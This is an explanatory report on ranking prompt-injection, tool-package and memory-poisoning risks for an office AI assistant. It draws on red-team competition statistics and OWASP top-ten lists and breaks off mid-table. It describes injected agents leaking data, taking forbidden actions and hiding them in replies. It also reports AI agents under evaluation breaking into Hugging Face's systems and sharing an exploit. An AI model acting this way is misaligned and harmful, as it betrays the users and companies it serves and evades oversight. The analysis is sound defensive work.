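Public competitions provide far more attack attempts than a company could make itself. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one against AI agents built on 22 language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Automated judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and human experts heard appeals.

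Participants could use both direct and indirect prompt injection. The paper reports these success rates:

| What the agent did | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopted a goal that conflicted with its rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates can't be chances per attempt, so the 27.1% can't be used to estimate an expected loss of $542,000 for class A. Their overall average is 12.7%, whereas 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. Gray Swan (2025) also lists rates per chat for each model, and the highest is 6.49%. The table may count only the attempts that participants submitted for judging. Indirect attacks may have worked better, but Gray Swan assigned different target behaviours to the two kinds of attack, so the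 indirect tasks may have been easier.

The organizers also selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them against 19 models. The attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one try each, and for most models they worked on nearly all behaviours with ten tries. The competition can therefore support a success rate of 3.4%, 12.7% or almost 100%, depending on whether the assumed attacker improvises or has a collection of proven attacks.

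Prizes affected what people tried. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model on a given task. The main ranking counted unique successes, so people had little reason to repeat one and more reason to keep working on models that were harder to break. They made 118,905 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of the lowest success rates, and 57,382 on Llama 3.1 405B, which had one of the highest. Five people tied for first place with 924 unique successes each, which suggests that they had run out of combinations to break.

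Criminals have different incentives from the competition's participants. The ranking gave a harmless but forbidden answer as much credit as a leaked medical record, while a thief would care only about the record. The rules also allowed participants to influence the agent only through text. Because they could not tamper with the software packages behind the tools, the competition provides no evidence about class B.

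### The successor competition

Gray Swan followed this with a recurring competition on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first round, held in late 2025. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

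Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for a verdict. The successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted, almost the same percentages as in the earlier competition.

The success rate also varied with the kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uses software tools | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
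| Writes code | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

These intervals are too narrow for most purposes. They show how much the rates would vary by chance if every attempt were independent, but a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and one template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Only eight scenarios involved agents that operate a computer, and a different eight could have given a very different rate. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents may have done better because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which resemble the models' safety training more closely.

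In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid what had happened. That definition suits a study of concealment, but a company loses its contract whether or not the assistant mentions it. About 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions also met the concealment criteria, compared with 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its share gives rough rates of harmful action, whether or not it was concealed, of 2% for Claude and 16% for Gemini. Gemini's rate is about eight times Claude's by this measure, compared with 17 times when concealment is required.

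The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organizers had asked model providers to switch off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-attempt attacks, and warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployments. An attacker who can try again and adapt may succeed more often.

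In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, is more positive. It thinks such competitions can inform users about the risks of different models. The two views are compatible. When the researchers reran successful attacks on every model, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely succeeded on the strongest. These results are good evidence for choosing the model behind the office assistant, but they don't help to decide whether hidden instructions or compromised packages should take priority.

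Gray Swan had held five more rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week contest, with large prizes, in which participants attack production agents, including the software around the model. The contest's results should be closer to what a company would experience.

### A fair test of several classes

A team that wants comparable rates for its own classes should first define one attacker for all the tests. For the office assistant, this could be an outsider with no account who knows which product the company uses but can't see its conversations. If the testers of class A can read the assistant's replies and the testers of class C can't, the difference in access will raise A's rate relative to C's.

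Red teams should test the assistant as staff will use it, with the same tools and filters. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface, attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

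Next, the team should define success as the harm it used to estimate the loss. In class A, a test succeeds only if the file leaves the company. In class B, the testers can put a harmless marker in a private copy of a package, and they succeed if the marker reaches the data a thief would want.

A company should give each class of attack equal hours or money rather than equal attempts, because an attempt on a package takes much longer than one by email. Each class also needs testers who know that kind of attack. The organizers of the indirect prompt injection competition hid the models' names and randomized their order, but people still spread their effort unevenly, so the company should assign the hours itself. It should also let testers follow up on failures, because in the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that single-message tests and longer conversations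 ranked the same models differently.

Suppose the team spends 120 hours on each class, and the results happen to match its earlier estimates. The last column combines the interval for the success rate with the team's figures for attempts and losses:

| Class | Test attempts | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden instructions | 400 | 8 | 2% | 0.9–3.9% | $17,000–$78,000 |
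| B, compromised tool package | 10 | 3 | 30% | 7–65% | $13,000–$130,000 |
| C, poisoned memory | 50 | 5 | 10% | 3–22% | $8,000–$55,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that any of the three classes could rank first. Class B is the least certain. Narrowing its interval to roughly ±10 percentage points would take about 80 attempts, or 960 hours, so the team may have to rely on expert estimates instead. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges show, because they treat the number of real attempts and the loss per success as known.

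The intervals also assume independent attempts. If the 400 emails are really 40 templates with ten small variations each, they may provide little more evidence than 40 emails. The team should record which attempts share a template and calculate the interval from the templates.

A measured rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were 129 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 3/129, or 2.3%. The result is excellent, but it doesn't rule out the 2% assumed for class A.

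Finally, the report should list every untested class and the reason it wasn't tested, because readers can easily mistake an empty row in a results table for a zero. If the team has no time to test class B, it should keep the experts' estimate and its wide range, so that B doesn't drop in the ranking just because it was hard to test.

### Time and cost to the first success

Success rates are hard to compare when an attempt means sending an email in one class and days of work in another. An alternative is to measure the time or money testers spend per success. In the example, this averages 15 hours for class A (120 hours for eight successes), 24 for class C and 40 for class B. Class B takes the most time per success even though it has the highest success rate per attempt.

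This measure also helps to estimate how often attackers will try. At $50 an hour, 15 hours of work cost $750. A criminal who expects to earn $500 from a stolen file will probably choose another target, but one who expects $20,000 may go ahead. A ranking by cost, like any ranking by ease of attack, leaves out the company's loss, so it is not a ranking of risks.

Averaging only the successful testers' times can underestimate how long an attack takes. Suppose five people each try a new attack for up to 40 hours. Three succeed, after 6, 10 and 20 hours, and the other two give up at 40. The successful testers took 12 hours on average, but that leaves out the 80 hours the other two spent. Dividing all 116 hours by the three successes gives about 39 hours, which is a better estimate of the average time to success if the chance of success stays constant from hour to hour.

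The chance of breaking a target often doesn't stay constant as testers put in more effort. Claude Opus 4.5 held out against 100 attempts in 37% of cases, and it might never fail in some of those, so an average time to success could be meaningless. It is safer to report the share of targets that testers had broken after each amount of effort, such as 10, 40 and 120 hours.

The first success may also take far more work than the second. Participants in the first competition needed about 29 attempts per success on average, and Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that one in 25 chats succeeded in Gray Swan's public tests. But Zou also reports that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over to other models. Once someone has found wording that works on the office assistant and shared it, the next attacker may need minutes instead of 15 hours. The team should therefore also measure how long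 a second tester takes with the first tester's notes.

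## How earlier rankings compared with later incidents

A team has to wait and see what attackers do before it can check a ranking of attack classes, whereas it can check a red-team result by repeating the test. A few rankings of AI risks are now old enough to check. The most direct comparison with incident data is OWASP's own check of its top-ten lists for applications built on language models.

### How OWASP made its lists

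OWASP published the first list in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Nearly 500 people joined the project, wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. They had very few incidents to work from. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical then.

The 2025 list, dated 18 November 2024, also came from practitioners' judgment, though by then many of them had built or attacked real applications. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second. Denial of service, renamed unbounded consumption, fell from fourth to tenth, then rose to sixth in 2026 as opinion shifted again. OWASP had no outcome data in 2024 that could have shown whether the drop to tenth was a mistake.

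For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to assign them to an entry in the ranking. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders worried that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the practitioners, but they wanted the records to count enough to move an entry when the records and the vote differed widely.

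Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti report how the vote and the records compared for four entries:

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Records | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Agrees with the records | Agree with the vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Agrees with the records | Agree with the vote | 6 | 3 |
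| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

Misinformation here means a wrong or misleading answer that is credible enough for a person or another program to act on.

A simple weighted average of ranks could not have kept prompt injection in first place. Even if it came 11th in the records, the best place outside the top ten, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure would rank higher, with an average of 2, if it came second in both. OWASP therefore either used a finer measure than ranks, such as vote totals, which reflect the size of a lead, or made an allowance for prompt injection. Invicti calls OWASP's explanation for the low count the main reason the entry stayed on top, so the case for ranking it first depends largely on whether that explanation is right.

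The combined ranking also depends on how much weight the vote and the records each get. Suppose prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the records, while misinformation ranked tenth in the vote and first in the records. Misinformation would have the better weighted average rank if the records got more than about 47% of the weight, so an even split would put it ahead of prompt injection. No one has tested which weighting best predicts later losses.

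### What the records count

OWASP calls its records incidents, but many of them may describe no harm. A vulnerability database lists flaws, many of which researchers report before any attacker has used them. In ordinary software, attackers are known to have exploited only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. A count of flaws therefore partly measures where researchers chose to look.

The comparison also depends on what the database covers. In January 2015, a news article reported that SQL injection vulnerabilities had risen sharply to their highest level in three years. SQL injection is an attack in which a website passes an intruder's text to its database as a command. The figures came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which takes its entries from the public CVE list. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) objected that CVE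 isn't guaranteed to cover every public disclosure. OSVDB ran another vulnerability database, so it had an interest in pointing this out. But the objection is sound, because the count for one class can rise when the list's editors catch up with a backlog or add a source.

AI-harm databases also favour harms that outsiders can see, because they rely on news reports. When a lawyer files a brief that cites invented court cases, the judge and the opposing side can find the error, and a journalist can read the brief. Instructions hidden in an email as white text leave no such public trace. Some databases also file several reports of the same event, so counting reports gives extra weight to events that the press covered more.

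The accidents in such databases may explain much of the gap for misinformation, because a model can give a confident wrong answer without an attacker. People voting on a list of security risks may have ranked misinformation low because they consider it a quality problem, not because they think it is rare. In the blog post *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026) describes writing down the three most important risks from memory before reading the new list. Eric chose prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information, but not misinformation. This is only one person's list, but it shows how someone thinking about attackers can leave out a failure that doesn't require one.

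The 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't classify are another source of error. The other 6,639 average about 664 for each of the ten entries, so the unclassified group is larger than an average entry. Many victims of prompt injection would be able to report only that an assistant behaved oddly and sent out a file, which would be hard to classify.

Even a complete count would rank the entries by frequency and not by expected loss.

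### Why prompt injection is scarce in the records

OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Several other explanations would produce the same low count. Each of them affects a different part of this product:

recorded injections = attempts × chance of success × share noticed × share reported × share filed as prompt injection

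Suppose attackers make 50,000 prompt injection attempts against many companies in a year, and 2% succeed. That makes 1,000 successful injections. If victims notice 30% of these and report 20% of the ones they notice, they file 60 reports. If analysts classify a quarter of those reports as prompt injection, the databases gain 15 records. The number of records would halve if better defences cut the success rate to 1%, but also if victims noticed only 15% of successful injections.

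Defences stop many prompt injections. The best models now resist most single attempts in public competitions, and companies add their own filters. But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is unavoidable and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. His statements are consistent with OWASP's explanation only if something outside the model, such as limits on the assistant's permissions, prevents the harm. Companies also defend against disclosure, which still ranks high in the records. OWASP's explanation therefore holds only if defences work much better against prompt injection than against disclosure, even though prompt injection is one of the ways disclosure happens.

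The explanation is also hard to refute as it stands, because many recorded injections could be read as evidence that the attack is dangerous, and few as evidence that teams are working hard to stop it. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Other participants and sponsors sell defences too. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for a test of the explanation.

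Records may name an attack's outcome but not its method. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten entries in rings. Ways into a system, such as prompt injection, are on the outside; weaknesses that make an attack worse are in the middle; and impacts, such as disclosure and misinformation, are at the centre. When a draft contract leaks, the victim will naturally report a disclosure and may never mention the email that caused it.

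This explanation fits the two largest gaps between the vote and the records, since a method ranked lower in the records and an outcome ranked higher, but two entries are too few to establish a pattern. If the explanation is right, supply-chain attacks and poisoning should also rank lower in the records, because they are methods too. Each fell one place in 2026, but only because excessive agency moved ahead of both, so their drop is not evidence for or against the explanation.

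Comparisons between rankings and later incidents depend heavily on how the incidents are labeled, as OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 shows. According to Claw Times, it covers a breach in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate their work against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. OWASP filed the case under both excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure on its language-model list. An analyst who allowed only one label per incident would have had to drop one of them. Because the attackers were using the AI themselves, the case provides little evidence of how often outsiders turn a company's own assistant against it.

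Many injections may go unnoticed or unreported. In October 2026, the email security company IRONSCALES surveyed 501 US technology and security professionals. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports that most organizations deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving one. If that is roughly right, public databases hold only a small share of agent incidents. But respondents may have counted trivial events, and the figure doesn't show how many incidents were injections.

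Vulnerability databases may also leave out prompt injection, because a model's tendency to obey planted text often has no affected version and no patch. The rest of the 2026 list suggests that this bias did not dominate the ranking. Improper output handling, in which programs pass a model's output to a browser or database without checking it, fell from fifth to last, even though it leads to the kinds of flaws that vulnerability databases have recorded for decades. Misinformation, which rarely counts as a software vulnerability, came near the top.

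The simplest explanation is that attackers rarely try prompt injection because phishing and stolen passwords still work. If so, the practitioners have overrated it for now.

Practitioners also knew that prompt injection had come first in both earlier editions. Anchoring on those lists could explain why the vote put it first again, though not why the records contain so few injections. Infosecurity Magazine reports that voters considered excessive agency a much greater threat than before, so they did not simply copy the old order. But anchoring may still be strongest for the top entry, which every article about the list mentions.

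### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that researchers or companies could measure:

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most injections | Blocked attempts, and successes behind strong and weak filters | Many attempts everywhere, with far more successes behind weak filters |
| Records name the outcome | The cause of each recorded leak or harmful action | Many began with an injection |
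| Victims don't notice | Harmless injections planted in working systems, with permission but without warning the staff who monitor them | Staff detect few of those that succeed |
| Vulnerability databases leave injections out | Separate rankings from vulnerability and AI-harm databases | Prompt injection ranks much higher in AI-harm databases |
| Attackers seldom try | Mail logs and decoy assistants | Few planted instructions arrive |
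| Voters follow earlier lists | Estimates from specialists who answer before seeing any list | Prompt injection does worse than in the vote |

Rereading old records is probably the easiest test to run. Two people could independently look for the cause of 200 recorded disclosures. If 40 of the disclosures began with an injection, the share would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. Records that don't mention a cause would need their own category, because counting them as "not an injection" would repeat the original mistake. OWASP could run another of the tests with data it already has, by ranking the entries separately for each database.

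More than one explanation may be true, and they have different consequences for the office assistant. Suppose hidden instructions would succeed 20% of the time without a filter and 2% of the time with one. With 50 attempts a year and a loss of $40,000 per success, the expected annual loss is $400,000 without the filter and $40,000 with it. Prompt injection could then be a company's largest risk before it installs a filter and a modest one afterward. If attackers make only one attempt a year, the expected losses fall to $8,000 and $800, and the company can delay installing the filter. If staff don't notice successful injections, the lack of recorded incidents is not evidence that the risk is low, and the company should improve its monitoring first.

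### How much the list changed between editions

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For n items without ties, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks,

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The 2025 and 2026 lists have the same ten entries, if hidden context exposure counts as the successor to system prompt leakage:

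| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| System prompt leakage / hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 4 |
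| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 58, so the correlation is 1 − 348/990, or about 0.65. Two random orders of ten items would agree at least this closely about one time in 40. Three entries account for 50 of the 58 points, and the other seven moved by at most two places.

The correlation measures how closely the new ranking matches the 2025 one. It would have been 1 if practitioners had repeated the 2025 order exactly, whether or not that order was right. If attackers had changed their habits during the year and the new list had reflected this perfectly, the correlation would have been low. A high correlation also isn't independent confirmation of the ranking when many voters knew the earlier edition.

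Measuring a ranking's accuracy requires comparing it with outcomes that were not used to make it. The 6,639 records can therefore be used to test the 2025 list but not the 2026 list, because they determined a quarter of the 2026 list. If the records ranked prompt injection last among the ten entries and misinformation second, the correlation between the 2025 list and the records would be only 0.2, even if the other eight entries stayed in their 2025 order.

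The low correlation of 0.2 could mean that the practitioners misjudged the risks, that the databases missed or misfiled the attacks, or both. The practitioners ranked how critical each risk was, which includes damage, so a fair test would compare their list with losses. No public database records losses consistently.

### The 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes

Some rankings are old enough that we can at least check which of their items have happened. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues at University College London published *AI-enabled future crime* in 2020. At a two-day workshop they held, 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies compared 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The participants considered how much harm each crime would cause, how much criminals would profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. The researchers then sorted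 the crimes into high, medium and low concern.

Most of these are crimes committed with AI and not attacks on AI systems. The ranking is still a useful comparison, because a panel made it before there were many cases:

| Crime | Concern in 2020 | What has happened since | Can the ranking be judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked audio or video of a real person | High (ranked first) | In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues | Partly: the crime is real and profitable, but its total cost is unknown |
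| Phishing tailored to the victim | High | Criminals use language models to write messages | Partly: victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a message |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Well-known vehicle attacks, such as the one in New Orleans in January 2025, had human drivers | Not yet: the period runs until 2035 |
| Data poisoning | Medium | Researchers have demonstrated it many times, but confirmed criminal cases are few | No: a successful attack may go unnoticed |
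| Fake reviews written by AI | Low | The problem was common enough by 2024 for a US rule on fake reviews to address it | Partly: the crime is common, but low concern was never a forecast that it would be rare |

Ranking faked audio and video first seems to have been right. Experts who had seen early face-swapping videos had reason to expect better ones, and fraudsters who already impersonated executives by phone and email could use them. Driverless vehicles were also rated "high", although far fewer people had the means to misuse them. Because the rating combines harm with ease, the absence of such attacks so far doesn't show which of the two the participants misjudged, if either.

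The panel's list of crimes also had no separate entry for fake sexual images of real people, which became a widespread abuse within a few years. An omission is easier to judge than a low rank because readers can confirm it without agreeing on the size of the harm.

### The 2020 survey that put poisoning first

In the same year, Kumar and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organizations. They asked each organization which attack on machine learning would affect it most. Poisoning was the most common answer, ahead of model theft.

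Publicity may have influenced the answers. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to post offensive messages within a day of its release, and one financial company in the survey said it feared something similar. The attack on Tay was one of very few famous attacks on a learning system at the time, so respondents would have remembered it easily.

Later incidents don't show whether the organizations were right. In two of the costliest known cases, ShadowRay and the compromise of LiteLLM, attackers exploited weaknesses in ordinary software around the models and did not poison training data. But Kumar and colleagues had asked about the effect of an attack, not its frequency, and a rare attack can have the greatest effect. A poisoned model may also work normally until someone uses the backdoor, so the few confirmed cases are little evidence of the true number.

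OWASP's 2026 list ranks data and model poisoning fifth, one place behind supply-chain risks. Three quarters of that ranking comes from another vote, so it is a weak test of whether the 2020 answer was right. The difference could mean that practitioners' opinions have changed, or that OWASP asked different people a different question.

As with the crime ranking, the clearest failure is an attack missing from the list, in this case prompt injection. It got its name only in September 2022, after companies had begun to build applications on language models. The organizations in the survey mostly ran systems that classified data or made recommendations, which don't take instructions in plain English. No weighting of the 28 answers could have added prompt injection to the ranking, though it came first in every later OWASP list. A ranking can become outdated when systems change, even if every estimate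 in it was reasonable.

### The agentic list and the incidents of 2026

OWASP published its first top ten for AI agents in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology companies contributed to the list, and an expert review board evaluated it, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). The list ranks agent goal hijack first and rogue agents tenth. OWASP had no agreed set of agent incidents to check the list against, so the events of 2026 are its first real test.

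Some entries clearly describe kinds of incidents that do occur. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 fits the fourth entry, on supply chains. OWASP classified the breach of the Mexican agencies under the second entry, tool misuse, although that attack began around when the list came out and continued into January.

Other incidents could support several different rankings, depending on who classifies them. In July 2026, according to Cross, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found a previously unknown flaw and shared a way to exploit it, and no human attacker took part. Cross calls this an example of supply-chain risk, the fourth entry. It fits "rogue agents", the tenth entry, at least as well, because the agents carried out the attack.

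There are also far too few incidents to test the order of the ranking. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up for the first quarter covers eight major incidents. If all ten entries were equally common and each incident had one label, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight belonged to the first entry. If one entry's true share of incidents were 15% and another's were 5%, an analyst would need about 150 independent incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

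The eight incidents are also not a fair sample, because they were chosen for their importance. The organization that wrote the list also chose the incidents and assigned the labels, which makes a good fit more likely. A stricter test would have outsiders collect the incidents and label them without seeing the ranks.

The list's completeness is easier to judge. All of these incidents fit within its ten entries, but "rogue agents" and "tool misuse" are broad enough to cover almost anything an agent does wrong, so the list would have passed this test for most sets of incidents that could have occurred in 2026.

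## Combining the evidence and revising the ranking as incidents arrive

Published rankings of AI risks are hard to check because they put the risks in order without estimates of how many attacks or how much damage to expect. A company avoids this problem if it ranks its attack classes by expected loss, because it then has to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success, and it can correct each estimate with later evidence.

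### Where each kind of evidence belongs

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimates | All three factors | Convert ranges to a common confidence level, then use equal or performance weights |
| Mail logs and decoy systems | Attempts | Add the attempts that sensors miss |
| Red-team results | Chance of success | Allow for the judge's errors and the testers' access |
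| Severity ratings | Who could try the attack and what a success could reach | Use the individual ratings, not the final score |
| The company's own incidents | Successes per year and loss per success | Allow for incidents that nobody noticed |
| Public incident databases | Whether attackers use the method at all | Don't treat counts as rates |

Public databases contribute least. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) acknowledges that its counts depend on who publishes, and one research site supplied the largest block of its records. It lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 records. Its sources also contain too little information about financial losses to sort incidents by cost.

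The team should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the experts saw the red-team results before estimating the chance of success, their estimates already reflect those results. Averaging the estimates with the red-team results would give those results too much weight.

### Why averaging ranks doesn't work

A team could instead rank the classes by each kind of evidence and average the ranks. For the office assistant, that gives:

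| Ranked by | A, hidden instructions | B, compromised tool package | C, poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Successes per year | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AIVSS score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average rank | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The order is B, A, C, which matches the order by expected loss only by luck. If someone adds a ranking by how easy each attack is for an amateur, with A first, C second and B third, the averages become 1.75 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.25 for C. A then moves to the top although nobody has changed an estimate. The table also counts the success rate twice, once alone and once as part of successes per year, while the loss per success has hardly any influence.

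Ranks and levels are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. The gap between first and second place could be $1,000 or $1 million. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an IT security example in which two scenarios get the same score although their risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

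Averaging several people's scores doesn't help. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) multiplies ordinal ratings to assess checks on radiotherapy, but acknowledges that averaging them across raters is not justified. Weighting the scores doesn't help either. OWASP's 75/25 split between votes and records still combines opinions about how critical a risk is with counts of how often something appears in a database.

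The average of two numbers has a clear meaning when both estimate the same quantity in the same unit, for example, if two experts each estimate the number of attempts per year.

### Simulating the uncertainty

All nine of the office assistant's figures are uncertain, and Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain that makes the ranking. A computer draws a random value for each figure from its plausible range, with likelier values coming up more often. It then multiplies the values and notes the order. One run might look like this:

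| Class | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 4% | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| B | 0.8 | 20% | $150,000 | $24,000 |
| C | 3 | 15% | $90,000 | $40,500 |

In this run the order is A, C, B. The computer repeats the process 10,000 times, and the share of runs in which B exceeds A estimates the chance that B is the larger risk. With that many runs, the share is usually within one percentage point of what an unlimited number would give, although extra runs can't correct a bad input.

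Simulation also gives more realistic ranges than multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends. Suppose each of three factors has a 90% range from 1/2.6 of its median to 2.6 times its median. Multiplying the ends gives a range from about 1/18 of the product's median to 18 times that median, which assumes that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the product runs from about one-fifth of its median to five times its median.

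Murray and colleagues take all the values in each simulation run from one randomly chosen expert, because an expert's answers depend on one another. One expert might expect 50 crude attempts a year with a 2% chance of success, and another might expect five skilled attempts with a 20% chance. Both expect one success a year. A simulation that mixed their answers could combine 50 attempts with a 20% chance and get ten successes a year, which neither expert expects.

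Their method has two weaknesses that also matter for the office assistant. It treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although an attack that works well will probably attract more people. It also captures uncertainty about the average loss but not the full spread of losses, so it probably underestimates risk when a few attacks do enormous damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately. When they applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, they advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

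### How likely the order is to be right

Suppose the simulation gives each class a median equal to its earlier expected loss: $40,000 for A, $60,000 for B and $25,000 for C. Suppose also that the uncertainty is log-normal, so the natural logarithm of the expected loss follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The 90% range for B then runs from about $12,000 to $311,000.

If the errors for A and B are independent, the difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of √2, so

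chance that B exceeds A = Φ(ln(60,000/40,000) / √2) = Φ(0.29) ≈ 61%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The same formula gives 73% for B over C and 63% for A over C. B has about a 52% chance of being the largest of the three. The full order B, A, C has about a 31% chance of being right, compared with 17% for an order picked at random.

The order is more certain when the estimates share errors. If the team overestimated the cost of every leaked file by the same factor, all three expected losses would be too high, but their order would not change. If the errors in the logarithms of the expected losses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that B exceeds A rises from 61% to 66%.

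### Tiers instead of ranks

A 61% chance is a weak basis for telling managers that B comes before A. The team can put the two classes in the same tier to show that it can't separate them on the evidence it has.

The threshold for separating two classes depends on how much worse a wrong order is than a tie. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, compare the gain from a correct order with the cost of a wrong one. If λ is the gain divided by the cost, it pays to order a pair only when

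chance that the order is right > 1 / (1 + λ)

They assumed that putting a pair in the wrong order does four times as much harm as putting it in the right order does good, so λ is 0.25 and the threshold is 80%. They used this rule to grade 97 large US employers by how much less often each employer contacted applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white names. Their preferred version had only four grades but explained nearly half of the variation between employers, and they expected it to put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order.

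With an 80% threshold, all three of the office assistant's classes belong in one tier. If the loss from a wrong order were only twice the gain from a right one, the threshold would be 67%. B would then rank above C, but A would tie with both, which no set of tiers can represent. The team would have to choose the grouping with the best expected result over all three pairs, which is A and B in the top tier and C below them.

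Many familiar rankings would shrink to a few tiers under such a rule. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software that calculates the uncertainty of ranks, finds that the United Kingdom's true rank in an international comparison of school mathematics scores could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Ranks at the top and bottom of that comparison are more certain than those in the middle.

### Which estimate to improve

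Before paying for more tests, the team should work out which estimate could change its decision. Expected loss is a product, so A would overtake B if any one of A's factors were more than 50% higher or any one of B's were more than a third lower. If an estimate's plausible range doesn't extend that far, that estimate can't reverse the order by itself.

Suppose the team can afford only one of two defences that cost the same. One halves the losses from A, saving $20,000 a year, and the other halves the losses from B, saving $30,000. On current figures, the team would choose the defence against B. Now suppose that one figure at a time has two equally likely values, and that the team could learn the true one before choosing:

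| Uncertain figure | Best saving if low | Best saving if high | Average | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
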